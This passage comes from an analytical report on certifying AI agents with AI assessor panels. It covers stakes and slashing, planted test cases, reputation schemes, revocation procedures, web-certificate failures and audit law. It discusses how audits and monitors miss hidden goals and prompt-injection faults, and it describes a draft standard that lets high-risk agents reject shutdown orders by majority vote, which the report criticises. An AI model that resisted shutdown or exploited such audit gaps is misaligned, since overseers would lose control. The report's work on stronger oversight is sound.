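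### Someone has to rule that the certificate was wrong

Slashing is simplest when a computer can settle the dispute. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a design in which a committee reruns a disputed AI job and compares the two outputs byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the committee find a mismatch, the company that ran the job loses stake. Rerunning the purchasing agent's audit this way could prove that the certifier used the model it named on the evidence it listed, but not that the model's verdict was right, because an exact rerun repeats any mistake.

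Supra would send disputed judgments to a second panel, but this works badly when both panels tend to make the same errors. Suppose each panel has nine members who are right 70% of the time, with Kohli's error correlation of 0.391 both within and between the panels. If cases differ in difficulty as assumed earlier, the second panel would uphold about 77% of the first panel's false passes, compared with 10% if errors were independent, so most challengers would lose unless they brought new evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the discovered errors would then lead to forfeiture, and the stake in the example would have to rise from $400,000 to more than $1.7 million to compensate.

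Punishing whoever disagrees with the majority is worse still. Kohli's panel was wrong on 280 sentence pairs, and on 229 of them at least one judge had the right answer. This rule would have fined those judges for correct answers. It would also encourage operators to choose models that predict how other models will vote, which would make the judges' errors more alike.

*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that assessors will be truthful if challenging a wrong result is profitable. The argument assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at a finite cost. That is reasonable for a double payment, which shows up in the bank's records, but perhaps no one can demonstrate that an AI system has a hidden goal.

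A sensible compromise is to slash a certifier's stake only when an external check shows that a certificate was wrong. The check could be bank records, an attack that others can reproduce or a fault planted in advance. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes something similar for deciding whether a deployed agent has caused harm. One part of the system attests facts, another judges what the facts mean, and people can challenge a finding of harm. For the purchasing agent, the first part might attest that it paid invoice 47 twice, and the second would judge whether this broke the requirement. Certifiers would go unpunished for wrong certificates that no external check reveals, but it is hard to see how to punish them fairly in those cases.

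### An AI model has nothing to lose

A human auditor who loses money or a licence is likely to remember it, but an AI model usually has no money of its own, and many AI agents keep no memory between tasks. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore has the system itself enforce penalties, for example by limiting what an agent may do. For serious violations, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

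Stakes can still work through the operator, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how much testing to pay for. But if the fee is the same for every verdict and only false passes cost the operator money, its safest policy is to refuse every applicant. Under Gujarat's rules of assignment, applicants could not switch to another certifier. Penalties for false refusals are therefore also necessary. Test sets that include sound systems can reveal these refusals.

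A stake large enough to prevent laziness may be too small to prevent bribery. In the example, a certifier that knowingly passes an unfit system has a 25% chance of losing $400,000, which is an expected loss of $100,000. An applicant that expects to earn millions from the certificate could easily offer more than that.

No deposit can cover very large losses. A deposit only has to exceed the gain from cheating to deter it, but a certifier that can lose at most $400,000 has no financial reason to prefer a $1 billion accident to a $1 trillion one. The accident might also happen long after the deposit has been returned. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their design, which relies on a separately certified safety limit for such cases. Insurance and damages can cover some larger losses, but nobody can pay for the worst ones, so the certifier needs to prevent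 the failures that cause them.

### Why too few people check

The deterrence condition treats the chance of discovery as fixed, but that chance depends on how many people look for errors. Suppose an outsider can recheck a certificate for $2,000 and would find any fault. If 2% of certificates are wrong, the outsider needs a reward of at least $100,000 per discovery to break even. If certifiers become so careful that only 0.2% are wrong, the outsider needs at least $1 million. Unless rewards rise that much, few people will keep checking, and carelessness will become profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

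Bigger rewards for challengers can also weaken the penalty on certifiers. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that a cheater can challenge itself through a second account and so avoid any loss. A certifier that hears of a fault in a system it has passed could use a second account to report it first and collect the reward. If challengers receive half of the forfeited stake, this trick halves the penalty. Paying them a smaller share makes the trick less useful but also gives honest outsiders less reason to check.

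A more dependable solution is to pay for checks whether or not they find anything, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The checkers then need supervision too, because they could collect their fee without doing the work. *VeriLLM* (2025) addresses this problem in a network where computers verify each other's runs of AI models. It makes tests look like ordinary work and pays only checkers that can prove they did the computation. This catches checkers that skip the work, but not those that do it and judge badly.

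Planted test cases help with both problems. Suppose the accreditor secretly submits a system with a deliberate fault as one in every twenty applications. If a certifier passes one, the accreditor knows at once and needs no ruling. The stake in the basic example falls from $400,000 to $40,000 or slightly less, because the chance of a detectable mistake rises from 0.5% to at least 5%. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

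A weak but honest auditor would lose a lot of money if each missed fault cost it a stake. Linking pay to the hit rate over many planted cases seems fairer, and Gujarat's accuracy bonus came close to this. But that bonus depended on how auditors ranked against each other, so under a similar scheme a fault that every AI auditor missed would not change anyone's pay. The accreditor should therefore also set a minimum hit rate. The method depends on assessors not recognising the planted systems, and disguising them takes effort when the subject is a complete AI agent with a company supposedly behind it.

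### Reputation as a penalty

Certifiers can put standing at risk instead of money. In Johnson's design, agents with a good record have more influence on votes. An agent's local reputation is

*r* = *α* / (*α* + *β*),

where *α* and *β* both start at 1. Each good outcome, such as a vote that matches the final decision, adds to *α*, and each bad one adds to *β*. An agent with 18 good outcomes and two bad ones would have a reputation of 19/22, or 86%. Old evidence gradually counts for less, and newcomers start with the minimum weight.

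Johnson tested part of the design in a simulation with 100 agents that judged 1,000 items, half of them good. The agents were simple programs with fixed strategies, such as voting honestly, approving everything or copying the agent with the highest reputation. In one scenario 40% of the agents voted honestly, and in a harsher one 25% did. The table shows what share of the accepted items were good.

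| Rule | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full design | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full design without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full design without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

In the simulation, reputation helped more when there were fewer honest agents, but hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most. Hiding votes places almost no burden on a certifier, so it should come before any system of stakes or weights. The simulation provides no evidence about penalties, because none of the graduated sanctions was triggered.

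The reputation scores also have the weakness of majority rulings, because they reward agreement with the final decision. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for them is circular, because they favour honest agents if honest agents already dominate the vote. The honest agents in the simulation voted according to each item's true quality, so it did not test what happens when honest models share a mistake. In that case a reputation system would raise the weight of the mistaken models. A better part of the design is that if a later dispute overturns an item's acceptance, everyone who approved the item loses a lot of reputation. A certifier could go further and base reputation only on planted cases and other external checks.

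Peer prediction is designed to reward truthful reports when nobody knows the correct answer. In one common version, two assessors judge the same applicants without communicating. They earn money when their judgments of the same applicant match, and lose the same amount when their judgments of two different applicants match. Two assessors that approve everyone match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. They can earn more only by responding to something specific about each applicant. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes peer prediction as a solution to the verifier's dilemma.

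Two AI assessors may both be responding to a shared misconception. If both accept the same well-written but false safety document, peer prediction pays them for it. Johnson notes that peer prediction methods need assumptions that may fail for models with similar training. These methods may help expose assessors that do no work, but they can't replace known answers.

### Evidence from a registry on Ethereum

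*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard that would let AI agents owned by strangers find and evaluate each other on the Ethereum blockchain. It has registries for identity, reputation and validation, and the validation registry resembles a register of certificates. An agent's owner names a validator and links to the material it should examine. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failed and 100 passed, and may attach evidence. It can change its answer later.

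The standard leaves stakes and slashing to whoever runs the validation. It also lets the agent's owner pick the validator, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A buyer who sees a score of 100 would need to know who gave it, who paid for it and what the validator would lose if the score were wrong.

By mid-May 2026, there was no experience with the validation registry to learn from. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks of Ethereum or two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Supra's document describes a design but reports no trial of its slashing rules.

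The reputation registry was in use, with more than 150,000 ratings, and it shows how common fake reviewers can become when ratings cost almost nothing to post. Xiong and colleagues classified 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, and that a single top rating could lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Requiring proof of a real transaction and a deposit from each reviewer would make fake ratings more expensive, though a reviewer who met both requirements could still be wrong.

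## Expiry, suspension and revocation of certificates

Buyers keep relying on a wrong certificate until someone withdraws it and they find out, even if the certifier has been penalized. A busy AI system can be used hundreds of thousands of times during a two-week delay. A scheme therefore needs rules for ending certificates as well as for granting them, and ending one requires different evidence and votes.

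### Why certificates for AI systems age quickly

The purchasing agent may change within a week of certification, whereas a bridge changes little in the year after its inspection. The agent's developer can replace the model, rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new payment tool, and customers can start using the agent for larger invoices than the certificate covers. Even an unchanged agent can become less safe, because thieves invent new prompt injections after the tests.

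A certifier can't repeat the whole assessment after every change. Fin puts the typical time for an AIUC-1 certification at roughly 4 to 10 weeks, so under such a rule a developer that updates its agent every fortnight would never hold a valid certificate. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), an internet draft that lapsed in July 2026, sorts changes by risk instead. Replacing the core model requires human review and recertification. For proposed updates generally, five AI models vote on the risk. Three votes for "low risk" approve the update automatically, but any vote for "high risk" sends it to a human board. The draft does not say which rule prevails when three models vote low and two vote high, though sending the update to the board is the safer reading.

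Small changes can also add up. A certifier should compare each update with the version it originally assessed. If it compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates that each made the system slightly worse could all pass.

### Four ways to lose a certificate

| | Usual cause | What a buyer can conclude | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The end date, or a change that the certificate names | Nobody has shown that the current version meets the requirements | Reassessment |
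| Suspension | A credible sign of a fault | The certifier is investigating | Quick, if the sign proves false |
| Revocation | Proof that the system fails the requirements, or that the assessment was unsound | The certifier no longer stands behind the certificate | A new application |
| Withdrawal of the certifier's authority | Proof that the certifier is incompetent or partial | Little about any one system, but all its certificates need checking | Rare |

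Keeping expiry, suspension and revocation separate makes it easier to act early. If revocation were the only option, a certifier would hesitate to use it after a first report of a problem, and a developer with a routine update would look as bad as one with a dangerous fault.

The EU's AI Act has rules for the expiry, suspension and revocation of certificates. Notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated to assess high-risk AI, issue the certificates. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum validity of five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and four years for a separate list of high-risk uses. A notified body could choose a shorter period, such as six months. Extending a certificate requires a reassessment, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*.

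If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate. Under *Article 44*, the developer can prevent this by fixing the fault before a deadline that the notified body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the developer can appeal. The length of the deadline matters because the faulty system can stay in use until then. At 50,000 uses a day, a 30-day deadline allows 1.5 million more uses. A restriction could limit the damage in the meantime, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment above €500. AI CERTs' *AI Regulation* reports that EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems beyond the original date of 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to learn from so far.

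### When the assessors change

A certifier also has to measure its panel again when a member model changes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) proposes rules for this. They determine whether the panel may vote, but do not cover what happens to certificates it has already granted.

Under their scheme, each panel has a signed record of its measured error limits, its quorum and the kinds of case to which both apply. The record typically expires after 30 days, and the panel must pass a test on fresh cases to renew it. The operator revokes it immediately if any member's model version or software changes, the panel's document collections or tools change, members become too slow or less capable, or an outside audit finds the panel approved something unsafe.

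Until the panel has passed a new test, the operator either applies a stricter vote or hands the cases to human reviewers. The stricter vote requires approval from every member except the number assumed to be hostile. On a panel of nine with one hostile member, eight must approve, which prevents false certificates only if at most six of the other members share an error. After an unannounced model update, nobody knows whether that condition holds. Human reviewers are the better fallback for certificates, and since an applicant usually loses little from a week's delay, the certifier can also wait until the panel has passed.

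A thirty-day limit suits a panel that approves thousands of small changes to computer systems, but it is expensive for one that certifies complete AI systems. Testing such a panel on 300 unfit systems, at the $2,000 per check assumed earlier, costs $600,000. A certifier that issues 100 certificates a month would have to add $6,000 to the price of each. It could save money with a longer limit, as long as it retests immediately after any change of version. If a model's provider can change it without notice, the certifier should also rerun a small fixed set of cases every day and check whether the answers have changed.

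Updating a panel member does not by itself make earlier certificates wrong. Discovering that a member had a blind spot all along is more serious, and a certifier that kept its voting records can start by recounting without that member's votes. Suppose a certificate needed seven approvals and got exactly seven, including one from the faulty model. It now has six, so the certifier should suspend it. A certificate with nine approvals, including the faulty model's, still has enough with eight. The other members may share the blind spot, though, so the recount only determines which systems to retest first.

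### How long a fault can stay hidden

The Cloud Security Alliance describes an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls alongside AIUC-1's quarterly tests, in which testers attack the agent. According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

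Suppose a fault appears at a random time between tests, which take place every *T* days, and each test has a chance *h* of finding it. The average time until discovery is

*T* × (1/*h* − 1/2).

The table applies this formula to the hit rates from AuditBench.

| Chance that one test finds the fault | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests | Weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 days | 15 days | 3.5 days |
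| 58% | 110 days | 37 days | 9 days |
| 22% | 364 days | 121 days | 28 days |

With quarterly tests and the lowest hit rate, the average fault survives for about as long as an AIUC-1 certificate is valid. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the fault. A certifier that sends the agent the same prompts every quarter may miss the same fault every time, so it should vary the scenarios and the auditor model.

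The company behind AIUC-1 also has mixed incentives to act on a bad retest. Zeltser notes that it writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It could lose a customer by revoking a certificate. Its founders answer that the company would directly bear losses on a certified agent. That gives it a reason to act on faults that lead to insurance claims, but less reason to act on harms that nobody claims for.

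### Which delay is cheapest to cut

The number of uses under a bad certificate is the number of daily uses multiplied by the total delay. If the purchasing agent makes 50,000 payments a day, and it takes ten days to discover a fault, two to decide what to do and one to spread the notice, that makes

50,000 × (10 + 2 + 1) = 650,000 payments.

| Improvement | Payments under the bad certificate |
|---|---|
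| None | 650,000 |
| Notice reaches buyers in one hour | 602,000 |
| Certifier suspends within two hours, and investigates afterwards | 554,000 |
| Both of these | 506,000 |
| Discovery takes five days | 400,000 |
| All three | 256,000 |

The delay in giving notice is probably the cheapest to cut, since one status service can cover every certificate the certifier has issued. Faster suspension is the next cheapest, but it needs somebody on duty and loses developers some business when the alarm is false. Even if both delays fell to zero, 500,000 payments would remain, so a certifier that wants a large reduction has to find faults sooner.

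More testing can help certifiers detect problems sooner, but there are cheaper ways. A program can compare the running version with the certified one and detect an unapproved update at once. If the system makes payments, buyers' accountants will notice many double payments before any auditor does, and they can report them if the certifier provides a way to do so. Neither method helps much in detecting a hidden goal that has not yet caused visible harm.

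The certifier should also publish the date from which the certificate was unreliable. Buyers can't undo the 650,000 payments, but with that date they know which ones to recheck.

### How much proof each decision needs

The purchasing agent got its certificate because none of 3,000 injection attempts caused an unauthorised payment. If a retest with 3,000 new attempts produced two failures, the certifier could not grant the certificate on that result. But two failures would not prove a breach either, because an agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would average three. Proving a breach with 95% confidence takes at least seven failures.

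With one to six failures, the certifier should therefore test further, and it may suspend the certificate meanwhile. Revoking only at seven or more failures would be too lenient as the sole safeguard, because an agent with twice the permitted failure rate would reach seven in only 39% of such retests.

The standard should state in advance that a new attack that works every time suspends the certificate until the developer has fixed the weakness. Such an attack may not belong to the collection of attacks named on the certificate, so the certificate would remain true even though any thief could copy the attack.

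When a claim rests on judgment, a failed second vote alone is a poor reason to revoke its certificate. If a panel of nine requires seven votes to grant a certificate, and its members are right 70% of the time and share errors as assumed earlier, about 13% of the fit systems that passed would fail a second vote even if nothing had changed. To revoke a certificate, the certifier should have to identify new evidence or a specific mistake in the first assessment.

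Suspension can rest on weaker evidence because it is short. Let *p* be the chance that the certificate is wrong, *H* the daily harm from leaving an unfit system certified and *L* the daily loss from suspending a fit one. Suspension is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

If the harm is nine times the loss, a 10% chance is enough for the certifier to act. For an agent that books meeting rooms, the loss might be larger than the harm, in which case the certifier should wait for better evidence.

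### Automatic votes and malicious complaints

An AI panel can vote within minutes at any hour, which makes it attractive for deciding suspensions. But rivals can exploit its errors by filing complaints against systems that have nothing wrong with them. The table shows how often the same panel of nine would suspend a system after a complaint.

| Votes needed to suspend | Unfit systems suspended | Fit systems suspended |
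|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 86% | 42% |
| 5 of 9 | 74% | 26% |
| 7 of 9 | 58% | 14% |
| 9 of 9 | 32% | 4% |

If ten of 100 complaints are justified, a quorum of three suspends about nine unfit systems and 38 fit ones. Unanimity would spare most of the fit systems but miss two thirds of the unfit ones. Even with unanimity, a rival that filed 20 baseless complaints would have a 56% chance of getting at least one suspension if the votes on different complaints were independent.

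A better defence against unfounded complaints is to require evidence that the certifier can replay. A complaint about the purchasing agent might include the invoice that led it to make an unauthorised payment. The certifier runs the certified version on that invoice in a closed test environment. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment within its conditions of use, a program suspends the certificate without a vote. A rival can then get a certificate suspended only by finding a real weakness, which is useful to know about whatever the rival's motive.

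The panel is still needed for complaints that nobody can check by replay, such as one based on a leaked document that suggests the developer hid test results. A panel of nine might use the following rules.

| Decision | Votes | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | 7 to approve | All the evidence the standard requires, and human review |
| Suspend after a successful replay | None | A person reviews it within a day |
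| Suspend on other evidence | 3 to suspend | A person first screens the complaint, and reviews the suspension within three days |
| Revoke | 7 to revoke | An external check or an identified flaw in the assessment, and a decision by a named person |
| Lift a suspension after a repair | 7 to approve | Tests on the repaired version |

Requiring three votes for a suspension prevents a single hostile or malfunctioning member from causing one. If seven votes were enough to revoke a certificate, 14% of fit systems that came before the panel would lose theirs, so a person with evidence beyond the votes should make the final decision. After a repair, the quorum is the same as for a new certificate, since a lower one would give developers an easier route to certification. The exact numbers should be based on each panel's measured errors.

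Human review can also fail when reviewers are overloaded, for example if a rival sends hundreds of complaints so that nobody has time to review the resulting suspensions. In that case, systems that can do serious harm should stay suspended, while suspensions of low-risk systems should lapse after three days unless a person confirms them.

### A working procedure

For the purchasing agent, the whole process could run like this.

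1. *Trigger.* A review starts after an unapproved change, a failed retest, a serious incident, a complaint that passes the first screen or the discovery of a fault in an assessor.
2. *Suspension.* The developer, the certifier's duty officer or an automatic check can each suspend the certificate alone. The panel can do so by vote.
3. *Notice.* Within an hour, the certifier updates a public register with the version affected, the reason and the date from which buyers should recheck payments. If details would help thieves, it withholds them until a repair is ready.
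4. *Reply.* The developer gets five working days to answer the evidence. It can have longer, but the certificate remains suspended.
5. *Decision.* A named person reinstates, restricts or revokes the certificate and publishes the reasons.
6. *Appeal.* People and models that took no part in the decision hear the appeal. A revoked certificate stays revoked until they rule, because otherwise every appeal would add to the exposure.

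Under the AI Act, notified bodies must report refusals, restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals to the authority that supervises them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. Buyers and other certifiers also need to see refusals and suspensions, because otherwise a developer could quietly let a suspended certificate expire and apply to another certifier.

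### How users find out

Companies called certificate authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. They issue website certificates, which confirm that an encryption key belongs to a web address. When an authority revokes a certificate, it adds the certificate to a revocation list or reports the change through an online status service.

Many browsers accepted a certificate if the status service did not respond. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the check and keep using a revoked certificate. Browsers could have prevented this by rejecting every certificate whose status they could not check, but then a failed status server could have made thousands of websites with valid certificates unreachable. The industry has increasingly turned to short certificate lifetimes. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029.

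An AI assessment that takes 4 to 10 weeks can't be repeated every 47 days, but its status can be renewed more often. Aylward's draft uses a short-lived signed token to confirm that a certified agent is still in a verified state. Agents in the low-risk tier check in every hour, and those in the medium tier every five minutes. At 50,000 payments a day, a one-hour delay exposes about 2,100 payments and a five-minute delay about 170. Under the draft, the authority also reissues a list of blocked agents every 15 minutes.

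If a token expires because of a network fault, stopping everything may be worse than continuing. Aylward lets medium-tier agents work offline for an hour on stored approvals, while high-risk agents get five minutes before they are limited to pre-approved actions. The purchasing agent could similarly keep reading invoices but leave payments to people. Any company that depends on a certified agent needs such a plan before a suspension, because finding and certifying a replacement can take months.

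The draft also lets high-risk agents reject a shutdown order they consider abnormal, such as one that would shut down a hospital, if more than 75% of them agree. The agents then restrict themselves and alert a human board. This protects against a hacked authority, but agents with the same fault may well vote the same way. It would be much better to give that power to the hospital's managers.

### Removing a certifier that many people depend on

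In the summer of 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's addresses on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in nine days later and revoked the fraudulent certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not alert browser makers. Attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, until a user there reported a browser warning in late August.

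Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days. Its records were too unreliable to show which certificates were false, so revoking them one by one was no longer enough. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September. Even this small authority was awkward to remove, because the Dutch government used it for online services. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week.

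Google took about three years to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, which had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. In September 2015, Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for its web addresses without permission. More improper certificates came to light in January 2017, and in March Google proposed withdrawing trust gradually. Its browser, Chrome, stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, about 19 months after the proposal. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates.

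The two cases differed in harm as well as size. Attackers had used DigiNotar's false certificates to spy on people, while no comparable attack was known in Symantec's case. But removing Symantec immediately would have triggered warnings on a large share of the web, and many users would have blamed their browser. The more people depend on a certifier, the more its removal harms those who did nothing wrong, and the certifier can exploit this.

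The same pressure arises when an issuer must revoke many certificates at once. In 2024, DigiCert found a flaw in how it had checked who controlled some web addresses, and industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke some 83,000 certificates. One customer got a court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates, and DigiCert gave some customers several more days.

Google found the first Symantec test certificates through public transparency logs, which record certificates so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates they never requested. DigiNotar's false Google certificate, which was not in any such log, went undetected for about seven weeks. A similar log for AI certificates would expose forged ones and show every change of status, including attempts to backdate a suspension. It would not reveal that a properly issued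 certificate belongs to an unfit system, because the developer requested that certificate.

In the EU, the national authority withdraws the designation of a notified body that seriously fails its duties. If the member state does not act, the European Commission can withdraw the designation under Article 37 of the AI Act, which matters when a government depends on the certifier. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, existing certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

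Nine months may be too short to replace the certificates of a large certifier that fails. If there are 2,000 of them and other certifiers can handle 100 extra assessments a month, replacing them all takes 20 months. Accreditors could prepare by requiring certifiers to deposit their evidence with a third party, so that a successor doesn't have to start again. They could also limit how many certificates in critical fields come from one certifier.

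AI-based certifiers may depend on the same judge model, which a list of certifiers would not show. If twenty certifiers use one model and it turns out to approve a dangerous class of systems, certificates from all twenty need review at once. An accreditor should therefore know which models each certifier uses and limit reliance on any one model, even if the certifiers are small.

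## Who answers for a wrong certificate

Revoking a wrong certificate protects future buyers but does nothing for those who have already relied on it. If a company trusts the purchasing agent's certificate and loses €3 million to payments the certified version should never have made, it will want to know why the panel approved the agent, whether anyone will be punished and who will pay. An AI panel can help explain its approval, but only people and organisations can be punished or made to pay.

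### Explanation, punishment and compensation

"Accountability" covers all three of these demands, and AI assessors do best at explanation. A model can write reasons for its vote in seconds, and the certifier can store them with the evidence, the instructions and the model's version. The certifier can also test those reasons by changing the evidence and repeating the vote, which is impossible with a human assessor, who would remember the first attempt. If a model's stated reason for approving the agent is that every payment matched the supplier register, the certifier can remove the register from the file and run the vote again. If the model still approves, that reason probably wasn't the real one. This test works only while that version of the model is available, and providers regularly retire old versions.

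Any punishment for a wrong certificate has to fall on the people who run the model, because the model has nothing to lose. A certifier can drop a faulty model from its panel, but that is more like replacing a broken gauge than disciplining an inspector.

Buyers can win compensation from a certifier only if it can be sued and has the money to pay. No country treats an AI model as a legal person. A founder could set up a company that owns only the panel and a small deposit, and the company could sign contracts and appear in court. But the buyer who lost €3 million could recover no more than the deposit.

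### What American law requires of an auditor

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026. As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. It creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

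Desai notes that the accord also leaves open how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an evaluator helped design the controls it is assessing. The accord defines so little that a developer could plausibly name an AI panel run by an outside company as its evaluator. Because the accord is a voluntary promise between companies and the White House, it would give no legal claim to a buyer harmed by that panel's mistake.

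Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) summarises the law, which covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law, including its own published safety framework. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

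Lawmakers argued about who could be that third party. The state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audit, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, and amendments then tightened the wording. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The report must list the personnel involved, and a lead auditor must sign it and certify the results. An AI panel has no employees and can't enter contracts, so the auditor will have to be a firm or a person, although models could do most of the auditing.

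The law also lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The auditor then couldn't send the files to models in the cloud. It would have to bring its own computers or run the panel on the developer's machines, where the developer might be able to interfere.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from the developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates no right for injured people to sue and no penalty for a careless auditor, though it leaves existing remedies such as negligence claims in place. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The act doesn't require the auditor to keep its working papers, which for an AI panel would include the votes and transcripts.

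Bramwell's (2026) column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. Auditors will probably rely heavily on AI as a result.

California approved two related laws on 9 September 2026, described in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations". The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. A 2025 version of the register bill defined an auditor as "a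 person, partnership, or corporation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. Under such a definition, the company that runs a panel could register, but the panel could not. Virginia has so far ordered only a study of licensing.

### Could an AI panel be a notified body?

The EU's AI Act is stricter about who may certify. Under Article 31, a notified body must have legal personality and be established under a member state's law. It must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

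An AI panel can't meet these conditions, but a notified body could hire a company that runs one. Article 33 requires a subcontractor to meet the same standards as the notified body, and the applicant has to agree to the subcontracting. The notified body remains fully responsible for the subcontractor's work and must be competent enough to evaluate it.

The Act doesn't directly address how the rule on competitors applies to panels built on commercial models. If OpenAI's model votes on a system built by Google, OpenAI might count as a subcontractor, in which case it would fail the independence test because it competes with Google. If the model is only a tool, like a laboratory's measuring instrument, the test doesn't apply to OpenAI. Notified bodies have an obvious reason to prefer the second reading, and regulators should allow it only if the notified body can show from its own tests that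 the model doesn't favour its maker or penalise rivals.

These rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the requirements that the bodies will assess AI systems against apply later. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers will assess most of the listed uses themselves, so notified bodies will deal mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need outside assessment.

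ISO's standards lead to a similar result. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires the certifier to be a legal entity, or part of one, that can be held responsible for its certification work. The certifier must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. At least one person must review the evaluation, and one or more people who took no part in the evaluation must make the certification decision. Certifiers of AI management systems follow ISO/IEC 42006, which builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard that has comparable rules on legal status and liability and forbids certifiers to outsource the decision.

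| Rules | AI panel as certifier | Company running the panel as subcontractor | AI panel as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not clearly excluded | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois audit law | No | Probably | Yes, if security terms allow |
| California's register | Probably not | Probably, if registered | Probably |
| EU AI Act | No | Only if it meets the notified body's own standards | Yes, under the notified body's responsibility |
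| ISO/IEC 17065 and 42006 | No | For evaluation, not for the decision | Yes |

The formal European and ISO rules therefore don't allow an all-AI panel to issue a certificate by vote without human review. A company could still sell such certificates privately, as long as it didn't claim to be a notified body or to follow those standards.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier with legal personality can still go years without compensating victims, as happened with thousands of women who had faulty breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone implants around the world. European law required a notified body to approve them, and in 1997 PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

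TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, the set of procedures meant to make every implant match the approved design. It also examined the design file, which named an approved medical silicone. These assessments allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. TÜV announced all eight of its factory visits in advance. It did not test implants or look through PIP's business records.

From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide this from TÜV. Before a visit, they could move the drums of silicone out of sight and prepare the paperwork.

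The fraud came out after surgeons saw more implants rupture than they expected and reports reached the French medicines regulator. In March 2010, its inspectors went to the factory, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. By then some 300,000 women had PIP implants. The company went into liquidation the same month, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

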